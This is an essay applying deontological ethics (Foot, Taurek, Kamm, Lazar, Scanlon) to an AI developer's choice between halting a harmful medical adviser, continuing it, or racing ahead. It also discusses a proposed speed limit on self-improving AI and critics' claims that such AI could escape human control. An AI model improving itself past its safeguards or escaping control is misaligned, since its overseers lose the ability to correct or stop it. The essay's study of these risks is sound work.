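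*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a broader power to pace development. Government agencies could block the training or deployment of models whose capabilities had outpaced their safeguards. The speed limit would require a developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the capabilities of future ones.

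A wait of this length could matter if each model helps build the next. Suppose the next model takes 120 days to build, and each new model halves the time needed for its successor. Ten generations would then take about 240 days, with the last few arriving within hours or days of each other. If every model must wait 60 days before helping to build the next, the same ten generations take about 840 days, and with a 90-day wait, about 1,140. The wait sets a minimum time for each generation, however clever the models become. The real effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working during the wait.

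Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which in this model gives about 380 days. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race. Amodei calls it an experiment that the company may extend, and says that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next one.

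A binding slowdown would not make everyone safe. Some people would miss cures that faster progress might have brought. Development would also continue, because Amodei considers stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

A law would put a leading company at less of a disadvantage than stopping alone, since its competitors would slow down too, so it is reasonable to ask whom the law would serve. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that when a bill Anthropic had been circulating leaked in October, safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise it.

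A developer that campaigns for a law must still choose another option alongside it, because it has to decide whether to keep its servers running in the meantime and whether to train the next model.

### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe AI company

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, led a public attack on the company called *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of quietly weakening its safety pledges. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories.

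The signatories include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as the accelerationist Beff Jezos. People with such different views could agree to distrust Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do. The statement calls on readers to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power", but does not say whether Anthropic should halt, slow down or let somebody else lead.

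Amodei's essay appeared twelve days after the statement and contains an answer to the charge of racing, though he may not have meant it as a reply. He writes that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and getting competitors to copy them, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. He admits that this works better for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

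Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence, and draws others into both. He adds that it could push for better practices while in second place in the race towards superintelligence. Amodei partly concedes this in a footnote, saying the approach still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead.

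This suggests a fifth option, following, in which a developer keeps improving its products but never trains a model stronger than the best one already in use elsewhere. It would not need its rivals' consent and would keep some of its revenue and influence. Its own models could still do harm, but it would not be the first to find out whether a new level of capability is deadly. If every developer followed, none would move ahead, so unlike racing, this policy would become safer as more companies adopted it.

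### One developer's conflict, or several developers'?

Philosophers including Ruth Barcan Marcus and Terrance McConnell distinguish a conflict that one agent faces from a conflict between agents. Foot's tram driver faces the first kind. Two ferry captains face the second kind if each has promised their passengers to be first into a harbour, because either captain can keep the promise but they can't both keep it. McConnell calls the second kind interpersonal moral conflicts. They are most troubling when both agents' duties come from the same moral theory, since the theory then requires two things that cannot both happen.

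Whether an AI race puts developers' duties in conflict depends on what those duties are. If each developer has a duty not to expose everyone to a serious risk of death, their duties don't conflict, because they can all fulfil them by stopping. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, which gives each of them an incentive to continue, but they are all still able to stop.

The developers would be in the captains' position if each had a duty to win. An American company might believe it must build powerful AI before an authoritarian state does, and a Chinese company might believe it must protect its own country from American domination. At most one of them can succeed. Even if only the developer that really is safest has a duty to win, every company in the race can believe it is that developer.

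A single developer that treats its rivals' behaviour as fixed could still face a dilemma, but not a conflict of constraints, because staying out of the race would at most allow harm rather than do it. Racing risks killing everyone, while staying out may let somebody worse control the world.

Marcus also argued that we ought to arrange our lives and institutions to make moral conflicts less common. On that view, a developer that expects competition to leave it with only bad options has a duty to work for rules that would give it better ones, even if it can't be sure of succeeding.

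### Does a short list excuse the developer?

A company that presents its choice as Halt, Continue or Race makes racing look more reasonable than it is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable" and notes that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. A leading company has more influence over the pace than one that is behind, so it has less right to call the pace inevitable.

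The developer can reply that nobody is obliged to do the impossible. It can't pass a law or make a Chinese rival stop training, so a joint slowdown isn't available to it until the others agree. This is a good reply to the complaint that it has not brought about a slowdown, but a poor one to the complaint that it has not repaired its own service, withdrawn the worst parts of it or stopped building stronger models. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He evidently thinks his own company could stop, so when he calls stopping infeasible, he must mean stopping the whole industry.

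The reply that stopping alone would not prevent the harm is also weaker when all the companies give it. If five people are leaning against a door and somebody is trapped behind it, each can truthfully say that stepping back alone would not free the prisoner, but that does not justify all five in staying. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan, so the consent that each company says is missing may be easier to get than it was. A developer does not know that its rivals would refuse until it has made them a definite offer that states which companies would have to stop, for how long, and who would inspect them.

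## How do deontologists rank options that all do harm?

Suppose the developer has looked for a better option and found none. Suppose also that switching off the medical adviser would be killing, although McMahan's tests imply that it is not for a hosted service. The developer then kills 40 people if it chooses Halt and 100 if it chooses Continue. We can consider Race later, because the case against it rests on a small probability.

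With two killings to compare, the developer needs some further rule, and philosophers have proposed several.

### The tram driver and the judge

In Foot's example, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters. Foot thinks the driver should steer towards the one man. In a companion case, rioters will kill five hostages unless somebody is punished for a crime. The culprit is unknown, but a judge could save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also exchange one life for five, but most people are appalled by it.

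Foot explains the difference, as in the Rescue cases, by distinguishing the duty not to interfere from the duty to help. The driver has a duty not to injure any of the six men and can't fulfil it towards all of them, so he should "do the least injury he can". The judge can fulfil that duty to everybody by refusing to frame anyone. The rioters may then kill the hostages, but saving them falls under the judge's duty to help. Foot thinks even the strictest duty to help gives way here, since parents may not commit murder to feed their starving children.

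It is therefore consistent to steer towards the one man but refuse to cut up one patient for organs that would save five. Foot's rule is to kill as few people as possible, and it applies to people like the driver, who will kill somebody whatever he does. It doesn't apply to the surgeon, who will kill nobody unless he operates.

Judith Jarvis Thomson challenged this explanation with a case in which a bystander can divert the tram, or trolley, by pulling a switch. A bystander who does nothing only lets the five die, so Foot's reasoning seems to forbid pulling the switch, yet most people think it permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomson came to think it impermissible 22 years later, after imagining a bystander who could also turn the trolley onto himself. Few of us would do that, and Thomson argued that if we wouldn't, we are no more entitled to turn it onto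 a stranger than to steal someone's wallet and give the money to charity. Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand such extreme self-sacrifice, but that we still have compelling reasons to limit the damage.

This dispute is about bystanders and does not affect Foot's verdict on the driver. A company that runs its own adviser resembles the driver, whereas a government minister with the power to order the adviser shut down is more like the bystander at the switch.

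### Taurek's coin

Foot offers little argument for counting victims, writing only that when the choice is between injuring one and injuring many there "seems only one rational course of action". Foot also assumes that if a drug is scarce, doctors should give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply rather than to one who needs all of it. John Taurek denied this in his 1977 article "Should the Numbers Count?". Taurek would toss a coin, and according to *Save the Five* he would do the same with fifty people on one side.

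A coin toss gives each of the six an equal chance of living, and Taurek asks who among them could then complain. He also argues that if the number of strangers creates an obligation, it is hard to explain why a person may save a friend rather than five strangers, as most of us think. Finally, saving the five is better for them but worse for the one, and Taurek doubts that it makes sense to call it better without saying for whom.

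Some of Taurek's followers think we must toss a coin, and others think we may choose either group. Jens Timmermann prefers a lottery in which every person has the same chance of being drawn, so the group of five has a five-in-six chance of being saved.

Taurek was writing about rescues, but his reasoning can be extended to the tram, since each of the six men has the same right not to be killed and as much to lose as any other. If the developer tossed a coin between Halt and Continue, it would kill 70 people on average. If it used Timmermann's lottery, with 140 tickets, it would have a five in seven chance of choosing Halt and would kill about 57 on average. If it counted lives, it would choose Halt and kill 40.

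Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon replied that numbers can matter even if nobody adds one person's loss to another's. In a version of a case Brooks discusses, Ann is in one sinking boat, Ben and Carla are in another, and a rescuer has time to reach only one. If Ben were alone, his claim would equal Ann's and a coin toss would be fair. But if the rescuer still tosses a coin when Carla is there, her presence has made no difference, and she can complain that her life has counted for nothing. On this view, Carla's claim breaks the tie between Ann's and Ben's.

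Michael Otsuka objected that this argument does combine claims. Carla's claim on its own only ties with Ann's, and it prevails only because Ben is in the same position as Carla. If so, Scanlon has not provided the alternative to adding up losses that he wanted. Kamm (2005), in *Aggregation and Two Moral Methods*, examines how the two sides understand comparing people in pairs, and what it means for one claim to balance another. Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, says that even if we obviously must save the many, neither Kamm nor Scanlon has explained why. Scanlon later said he had been under "no illusion" that he "had solved the problem of aggregation" (quoted in Zhang 2024, *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*). Taurek can also reply to Carla that the coin gives her the same chance as Ann, so nobody has ignored her.

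*Save the Five* therefore starts from a premise that Taurek's followers might accept: if we can improve one person's chance of survival without affecting anyone else, we should. Suppose a die roll has decided which of six people is stranded on a small island while the other five are stranded on a big one. Nobody has seen the result, and there is one rescue ship. Consider only Alex, one of the six. One button saves him if he is on the small island, and another saves him if he is on the big one. We should clearly press the second, which gives him a five in six chance instead of one in six.

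Suppose we then make the same choice separately for each of the six people. Pressing the better button every time saves the five whose numbers did not come up, as sending the ship to the big island would. Each of the other 63 possible combinations of buttons leaves somebody with a one in six chance who could have had five in six without lowering anyone else's chance. *Save the Five* concludes that the most promising version of Taurek's view does not apply to rescues of strangers, which are the cases Taurek had in mind.

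The argument works well when nobody knows who is on which island, but the adviser's users know more than that. Suppose the 10 million people who rely on the adviser are among the 100 million exposed to its errors. Halt raises their chance of dying from one in a million to four in a million, and removes a one in a million chance of dying for the other 90 million. Neither choice is better for everyone, so a developer that wants to count victims needs a different argument. Perhaps the strongest support for counting is still that we find it very hard to believe the tram driver, who is heading for fifty people and could steer towards one, should flip a coin.

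### Which right is the most stringent?

Counting victims makes sense only if each would lose roughly the same amount. If the tram would kill the one man but only bruise the five, the driver should bruise the five. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have several basic duties, such as keeping promises, helping others and not injuring them, and that no formula ranks them in every case. When they conflict, we must judge which is strongest in the circumstances.

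This assumes that a right can lose to a weightier one and still be a right. In *Two Conceptions of Rights*, Brink (2024) calls this the contributory conception, on which rights are important reasons that often, but not always, decide a question. Robert Nozick instead treated constraints as absolute limits on what we may do to people in pursuit of any goal. Portmore explains in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that such a limit holds even if an agent's goal is to break it less often. An absolute constraint against killing can't rank Halt above Continue, because it forbids both. An exception for killings that save at least a thousand lives (Portmore's figure) would not help a developer whose options kill 40 and 100 people.

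If rights can be weighed, the obvious way to rank them is by what they protect. Thomson (1990), in *The Realm of Rights*, holds that a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would be for the person who holds it. The right not to be killed therefore ranks above the right not to be bruised, and the right to a year's subscription ranks far below both.

Portmore uses an example to show why we might compare people one at a time. In it, you could give Juan a severe headache for ten minutes to spare five other people a mild headache of the same length. Even if fifty minutes of mild headache would be as bad as ten minutes of a severe one, no one would suffer all fifty. Juan can reasonably refuse because each of the five would suffer only ten minutes of mild headache, which would leave them less badly off than him.

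The rule that the gravest claim always wins is hard to accept when the lesser harms are also serious. It implies that the tram driver should cut off the legs of a thousand people to avoid killing one. Most of us would think that at some number the lost legs outweigh the life. But then the numbers matter again, and the rule doesn't specify where the limit is. Ross would have accepted this, since he thought such questions were matters of judgement. But a hospital whose patients are about to lose the adviser may feel it deserves a fuller explanation than an appeal to the company's judgement.

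In the invented case everyone stands to lose a life, so the options do not differ in what the rights protect. Some deontologists think it is worse to kill a person as a means than as a side effect, but nobody's death would serve the developer's purposes. A better basis for ranking the options is Kamm's observation that people who die when help ends may lose only the life that the help was giving them. This is not true of the people killed by the adviser's errors. If this difference makes the right of the 100 more stringent, the developer has a second reason to prefer Halt, which might still hold if the numbers changed.

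### From five people onto five others

Counting victims also implies that the driver has no reason to prefer either track when there are five people on each. Kamm defends the distinction between doing and allowing harm with a similar case, in which a bystander could turn a trolley away from five people and onto five others. It seems clear that the bystander must not turn the trolley, but if killing were no worse than letting die, it would not matter what the bystander did.

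The same issue arises with larger threats. Kamm (2024) asks whether we may redirect a flood, or an unmanned missile, from a large city towards a country town with few people in it. The townspeople would be in danger only because somebody decided to save the city, whereas the danger to the city did not come from a decision to save the town.

A developer might take this as a reason to favour whichever option is already under way. The adviser's errors are already killing people, while the 40 are safe as long as it stays on, so shutting it down looks like turning the trolley.

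It matters here who is at the switch. Suppose that a new killing counts as heavily as *k* deaths that one merely allows. The verdict on five against five shows that *k* is greater than 1, and the common view that a bystander may kill one to save five suggests that *k* is no more than 5. A minister who would kill 40 people to save 100 should act only if

40*k* < 100,

which requires *k* to be below 2.5. Neither trolley case tells us whether it is. The minister therefore has a real difficulty, if ordering the adviser off counts as killing. So does anybody else who had no part in the errors.

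This difficulty doesn't apply to the developer, who is like the driver of the trolley. If it leaves the adviser on, it kills the 100 people rather than letting them die. A driver with five people on each track has no special permission to run over the five straight ahead. They have as strong a complaint against being killed as the other five would have if he steered into them. It might still be reasonable for him to stay on course when everything else is equal, since swerving would gain nothing. But that reason doesn't apply to the developer, because its choice is between killing 40 people and killing 100.

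Calling Continue "already under way" is also misleading. Each fatal answer starts a new harmful sequence, and Continue therefore creates 100 new threats.

### Harming now to avoid harming later

A constraint against killing forbids you from killing one person even to stop someone else from killing five. But suppose you would otherwise commit the five killings yourself. The usual explanation of constraints is that they concern each agent's own acts. Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, points out that this explanation gives no guidance here because you would be the killer either way.

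Portmore thinks that we should give special weight to minimizing the wrongs we ourselves commit. In a case he discusses, Joe has promised to help Mark, Bill and Frank move house in the same week, but finds that he can help either Mark or both Bill and Frank, not all three. It seems that he should help Bill and Frank. Now suppose that David made the promises to Bill and Frank, and that he can keep them only if Joe breaks his promise to Mark. Then it seems that Joe should help Mark. Portmore concludes that Joe has a special responsibility for his own promises that he does not have for David's.

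This view is harder to accept in cases of killing. In Kamm's Guilty Agent case, a man has planted a bomb that will kill five people unless he shoots somebody else and puts the body over it. If he shoots, he will have killed one person instead of five, but it seems plain that he may not shoot. Portmore replies that the man should minimize the number of people he treats as mere means, which is roughly to use them in a way they could reasonably refuse. He has already treated the five this way by planting the bomb, and he can't undo that, so shooting somebody else would raise the number to six.

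Portmore's answer fits the bomb case, but it gives agents no special reason to rescue their own past victims. In his example, you have poisoned one man, someone else has poisoned two, and you have enough antidote to save either your victim or the other two. Portmore's theory can imply that you should save the two, whereas Hanna concluded that in Poisoner you should warn your own victim even if you could save five strangers instead. Portmore can say that no one should prefer a cleaner record to another person's life, but your victim might reasonably think you owe him more than you owe a stranger.

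Johnson denies that we may violate a constraint to commit fewer violations overall, and argues that constraints are relative to a time as well as to an agent. On this view, you may not kill now even to stop yourself from killing more people later. Steuwer, in *Constraints, You and Your Victims*, also denies that we may minimise our own violations, but appeals to the relation between an agent and the person they are about to wrong. *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations* argues instead that we have a duty to violate some rights now when this is necessary to prevent ourselves from violating more later. It derives this duty from widely accepted requirements of consistency in choice.

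Much depends on what "necessary" means. Portmore considers someone who will wrong two people tomorrow if they don't wrong one person today, although they could refrain both times. He thinks they should refrain today, because the best they can do is wrong nobody. Joe doesn't have that option, because there aren't enough days in the week. An AI company might say that it has to release a flawed model now because its investors will otherwise push it into releasing a worse one in the spring. Unless the investors can force it to, the company can refuse to release either model, and its prediction that it will give in doesn't excuse harming anyone today.

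With Halt and Continue, the developer has no harmless option, and it can reach a bad result if it considers only what it is doing now. Suppose that the 100 deaths under Continue are spread evenly over a year and that a shutdown would be permanent. This week, leaving the adviser on would kill about two people, while switching it off would condemn 40. The developer therefore leaves it on. If it reasons the same way every week, it will have killed 100 people by the end of the year.

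Someone who thinks constraints are relative to a time could avoid this by treating the decision to run the adviser for a year as a single act, but they would have to explain why a year is the right length. At this rate, Continue reaches 40 deaths after 146 days, so a developer that planned only one quarter ahead would still leave the adviser on. Making the shutdown reversible would be a more practical solution. If the 40 deaths from Halt would also be spread evenly over the year, a week with the adviser off would cause fewer than one death on average, and a week with it on would cause about two, so Halt would be the better option at each weekly decision.

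### May one refuse the lesser evil?

Foot says that the driver *should* steer towards the one man. Most deontologists say only that Thomson's bystander is permitted to turn the trolley. Frowe (2018) argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* that the bystander must turn it. Turning it would rescue five people, and we ordinarily have a duty to rescue people unless doing so would demand too much of us or violate somebody's rights. If turning the trolley is permissible, it infringes the right of the man on the side track but does not violate it. Pulling a switch also demands little of the bystander, so neither exception applies.

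One could object that becoming a killer does a person serious harm, and that morality should not require anyone to accept that harm for strangers. Drivers who have killed someone by accident are often haunted by it for years, and the bystander would have killed on purpose. But it is not obvious that the bystander's peace of mind matters enough to justify letting five people die.

*Must we turn the trolley?* (Lillehammer 2023) defends the common view against Frowe, and *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (Gordon-Solmon 2023) examines how best to defend it. One promising defence is that some reasons balance only roughly. Someone may be torn between a job abroad and staying near their elderly parents, and remain just as torn if the job pays £500 more. If the two choices had been exactly equal, the extra money would have settled the matter. The reason not to kill one person and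 the reasons to save five may also be roughly balanced, so that saving a sixth would not settle the matter either. The bystander would then be permitted to choose either option across a range of numbers. For example, using invented figures, killing one person might be permissible to save four but not obligatory unless it would save twenty. The range would be wider for more stringent rights, since infringing them takes more to justify.

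This defence explains why a bystander may sometimes refuse to act, but it gives the developer much less room to refuse. A bystander who refuses has killed nobody, whereas a developer that refuses to shut down its adviser because it doesn't want to be a killer goes on to kill 100 people. The developer also can't argue that a duty not to kill is competing with a weaker duty to help, because it has a duty not to kill on both sides. The two duties could still be roughly balanced if the rights differ in kind, as they might if dependence on the adviser matters, but that difference counts in favour of Halt, as the numbers do. A developer that accepts Foot's rule therefore has to choose Halt and can't treat it as an optional act of conscience.

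### Forty deaths against a hundred

Each rule gives the developer an answer, and some of the answers would change with the facts.

| Rule | Answer, if Halt kills 40 and Continue kills 100 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Kill the fewest people | Halt | Halt killing more people than Continue |
| Numbers do not count | Toss a coin, or choose either | No change in the numbers alone |
| Most stringent right first | Halt, if dependence on the adviser weakens a claim; otherwise a tie | Continue causing only minor injuries |
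| Create no new threat | Halt, because Continue also creates new threats | Someone other than the developer making the decision |
| Keep down one's own killings over time | Halt | A third option that kills no one |
| Look only at what one is doing now | Halt, if the developer can reverse it or plans a year ahead | A permanent shutdown judged week by week |

Most of the rules favor Halt. Even Taurek's followers can accept it, although those who insist on a coin toss can do so only if the coin lands on Halt. The developer can justify Continue only by a coin toss that lands on it or by judging a permanent shutdown one week at a time, and few boards would want to defend either method in public.

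Their agreement depends on the figures. Suppose that Halt would kill 150 people and Continue still 100. Foot's rule now favours Continue. Someone who thinks that the 150 have weaker claims, because they are losing only what the adviser gave them, might still favour Halt. If each of their claims has a fraction *w* of the weight of an ordinary claim not to be killed, Halt is better when

150*w* < 100,

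which is true if *w* is below two-thirds. Nobody has a method for measuring *w*. A developer in that position would have to decide whether a patient who dies without its help has two-thirds as strong a complaint as one who dies of its mistakes, and then explain the answer to both families.

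## How does a certain harm rank against a small chance of killing everyone?

Race will very probably turn out to be the best of the three options. Nobody dies under Race in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, whereas Halt leads to 40 deaths and Continue to 100. A developer might therefore choose Race because it is most likely to be the right choice.

An example of Frank Jackson's, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why this is bad reasoning. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without quite curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should plainly prescribe A, although she knows it isn't the best of the three. Sometimes one ought to choose an option that probably won't turn out best, so the developer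 needs a way to weigh the one bad case in 10,000 against 40 or 100 deaths. Suppose, as before, that switching off the adviser would be killing, so that every option carries some chance of killing people.

### A ban that starts at some probability

Some deontologists hold that constraints are absolute. Elizabeth Anscombe, for example, thought it wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, whatever the consequences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, asks what such a view implies when nobody is certain of the facts. A ban on every act with any chance of punishing an innocent person would rule out criminal trials, while a ban only on acts certain to do so would almost never apply. The natural compromise is a threshold, such as a 10 per cent chance, above which the act is forbidden regardless of the benefits.

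Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, devised a problem for thresholds. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot him. You believe that you should shoot a skier who means to kill, and that you must never shoot one who doesn't know what he is about to do, but you don't know which kind either of them is. Suppose that each has a 9 per cent chance of being innocent, and that you may shoot only if the chance of killing an innocent person is below 10 per cent. You may then shoot either skier. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.91<sup>2</sup>, or about 17 per cent, so you may not shoot both. If you could kill both with one bullet, it seems that you would not be allowed to, even though you could kill them with two separate shots.

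The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with the adviser. Its chance of killing any particular person under Continue is one in a million, far below any plausible threshold, but it is almost certain to kill somebody. An absolute ban on killing never applies if the developer assesses each person separately, but if it assesses the service as a whole, the ban rules out both Continue and Halt. Race has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing anyone, so the only option the ban would then permit is the one that might kill everybody.

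An absolutist could avoid this by setting the threshold below 1 in 10,000, but would then have to forbid people to drive. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and 3 in every 1,000 accidents are fatal, so the lifetime chance of being in a fatal accident is about 1 per cent. They also doubt that one threshold could suit every act. Suppose you are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit, and its chance of killing one person is just below the threshold. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, surely you should reconsider.

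*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) defends thresholds by basing the constraint on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 9 per cent chance of being shot while innocent, but he can't add the other skier's chance to it, so you may shoot both. On this view, with a limit of, say, 1 in 100,000 for each person, the developer could choose Halt or Continue but not Race.

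Huemer has a counterexample to limits of this kind. Joe is fighting a just war and has two ways to end it at once, each of which would save far more people than it kills. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten large cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. Nobody in those cities has more than a 10 per cent chance of dying, so if the limit is 10 per cent per person, Joe must destroy the city rather than shoot the brother.

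One could instead apply the limit to everything an agent does over time. Huemer objects that a jury would then need stronger evidence if its members had already convicted someone who might be innocent, so juries could convict one defendant on 95 per cent certainty but need 99 per cent for another. This is a good objection for juries, but it is much weaker for a company that plans a series of releases, because the same people decide whether to run the whole series of risks.

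Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, thinks an absolutist should assess each choice separately, even if one bullet carries out two choices. But Tarsney also presents a chain of cases that raises a problem for this view. Suppose you may run a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten people. It seems that you may then do so a thousand times, with different people each time, and that you may do it all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or a master button that works them all. Now suppose the master button is the only one. Pressing it is 99.996 per cent certain to kill somebody and will kill ten people on average. If that is permissible, making it certain that exactly ten people die can hardly make it wrong. But then you are killing ten people to save 10,000, which an absolutist says you may not do.

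Tarsney thinks the least implausible place for an absolutist to stop is where the separate buttons disappear, because only one choice remains. In the invented case, Continue is a choice of this kind because the developer decides about the whole service, not one patient at a time, so the ban would still rule it out. Absolutists have proposed more elaborate models, such as the one in Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority*, but the simple threshold is a very poor guide for a developer.

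### Weighing reasons by their probability

Seth Lazar is a deontologist who thinks constraints can be weighed. In *Duty and Doubt*, he uses methods from decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. On his approach, the developer should list the possible outcomes of an option, score each by the strength of the moral reasons for and against taking the option if that outcome occurs, multiply each score by the outcome's probability, and add up the results.

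The deontology is in the scores. They can count a killing as much worse than a death one allows, and can give an agent more reason to avoid killing than to prevent killings by others. A surgeon who uses this method can therefore still refuse to cut up one patient to save five. Suppose that the reason against killing one person has strength *K*. The scores against the developer's options are:

- Halt: 40*K*
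- Continue: 100*K*
- Race: 0.0001 × 8,000,000,000*K* = 800,000*K*

Halt ranks best, and its lead would be larger if switching off the adviser merely allowed people to die. Race would match Halt only if Race's chance of catastrophe fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200 million.

Instead of discounting a reason in exact proportion to its probability, one could ignore any possibility that is unlikely enough. Lazar objects that the result then depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. A developer that ignored anything below 1 in 100,000 would have to consider Race's chance of catastrophe as a whole, but could ignore it if it were divided into a hundred different catastrophes, each with a chance of 1 in a million. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) likewise argues that ignoring even extremely remote possibilities seriously damages an agent's ability to decide rationally.

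Lazar admits that proportional weighting is surprisingly hard to justify, but thinks that most reasons for departing from it belong in the scores. For instance, Lazar holds that a killing is worse the more likely it seemed beforehand, because taking a bigger risk with someone's life shows them less respect. A developer could argue on this basis that a death from a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening should count for less than a death it was sure to cause. But Race beats Halt only if each of the 8 billion deaths has less than one 20,000th of the weight of a death under Halt.

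Lazar also doesn't think that people must always take the option with the best score. Under one rule he proposes, you may choose a worse option if every better one would demand an unreasonable sacrifice from you. The rule explains why you needn't give your life to save a stranger, but it would be a strange defence of Continue, because the company would have to say that losing revenue was too great a sacrifice to make for 60 fewer deaths.

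Tarsney complains that this approach gives up most of what was distinctive about deontology. That is partly true when every option kills, because the *K* appears in each line and cancels out, leaving the same sum a consequentialist would do. But the *K* doesn't cancel out if someone else will do the killing or if Halt only allows people to die, and in those cases the two theories can disagree.

Lazar finds it harder to accommodate the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a life. Suppose you can treat either a patient who might die or a crowd who might get headaches. If the patient were sure to die without treatment, the headaches wouldn't count at all. But because the patient might survive anyway, the headaches do count, and if the crowd is large enough they outweigh the risk to the patient's life. Lazar says one can either repair this with a more complicated theory or drop the objection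 to adding small harms together.

The invented case doesn't weigh deaths against headaches, but the method still treats 8 billion deaths as 200 million times as bad as 40. Anyone who agrees with Taurek that no one suffers the total harm will want to know why the total should decide the matter.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed, asks whether one can justify an act to each person it affects, instead of adding up harms across people. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains that, on this view, an act is right if it follows a principle that no individual could reasonably reject for reasons of their own. People can't combine their complaints. But if an act is risky, it is unclear how to measure each person's complaint. One can measure it ex ante, by the chance of harm the person faces beforehand, or ex post, by the harm that somebody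 ends up suffering.

Suppose that a disease will leave a million children lame in one leg, and that a vaccine would prevent this but kill ten of them, with no way to tell in advance which ten. Each child is certain to be lame without the vaccine and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying with it, so most parents would probably accept it. On the ex ante view, which measures complaints by each person's prospects beforehand, there is no serious complaint against the vaccine. On the ex post view, which measures them by what actually happens to people, ten children will lose their lives so that others can walk properly, and a lost life is a much graver complaint than a lame leg. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) is the best-known defence of the ex ante view. The ex post view makes it hard to justify any useful activity that is bound to kill somebody, such as aviation, since planes occasionally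 fall on people who never fly.

Rüger nevertheless rejects Frick's view and prefers an amended ex post one. A common amendment discounts the worst complaint anyone might end up with by the chance that somebody will have it. This allows a surgeon to perform an operation that will very probably hurt nobody, but it does little to justify aviation, which will almost certainly kill somebody.

These two ways of measuring complaints and the expected number of deaths lead to three different choices.

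| What the developer keeps as low as possible | Halt | Continue | Race | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 40 | 100 | 800,000 | Halt |
| The largest chance of death that any one person faces (ex ante) | 4 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 | Continue |
| The worst single death, discounted by the chance that it occurs (discounted ex post) | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | 1 in 10,000 | Race |

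The ex ante rule favours Continue because it spreads the danger over ten times as many people as Halt does, even though it kills more than twice as many. If a developer exposed all 8 billion people to the adviser's errors at the same rate, about 8,000 of them would die, but the largest individual risk would still be one in a million. The rule would therefore still rank that option above switching off the adviser, which would kill 40.

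Public health officials face a similar choice, which the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose called the prevention paradox. A small reduction in everyone's risk can save more people than a large reduction for the few most at risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many such cases, but concludes that it may not provide a complete ethics of risk.

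*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism also cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If a one-in-a-million risk was acceptable to everyone, it is hard to see what the company owes the family of a patient who died from it, yet most of us think it owes them something.

The discounted ex post rule favours Race because it measures harm by the worst loss a single person could suffer. Nobody can lose more than their own life, so under this rule a catastrophe that kills 8 billion people is no worse than an accident that kills one. The options then differ only in how likely they are to kill someone, and Race is by far the least likely to.

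### What a defender of each rule would give up last

Someone who minimises expected deaths assumes that deaths add up, that each counts equally and that a death's weight is proportional to its probability. Lazar could easily give up equal weight, since the scores can reflect the difference between doing and allowing harm. Lazar also has ways to limit how far harms add up when they are unequal. A defender like Lazar would give up proportional weighting last, because without it there is no settled way to combine the stakes with their probability. Halt scores so far ahead of Race that it would stay ahead under most changes to the other two assumptions.

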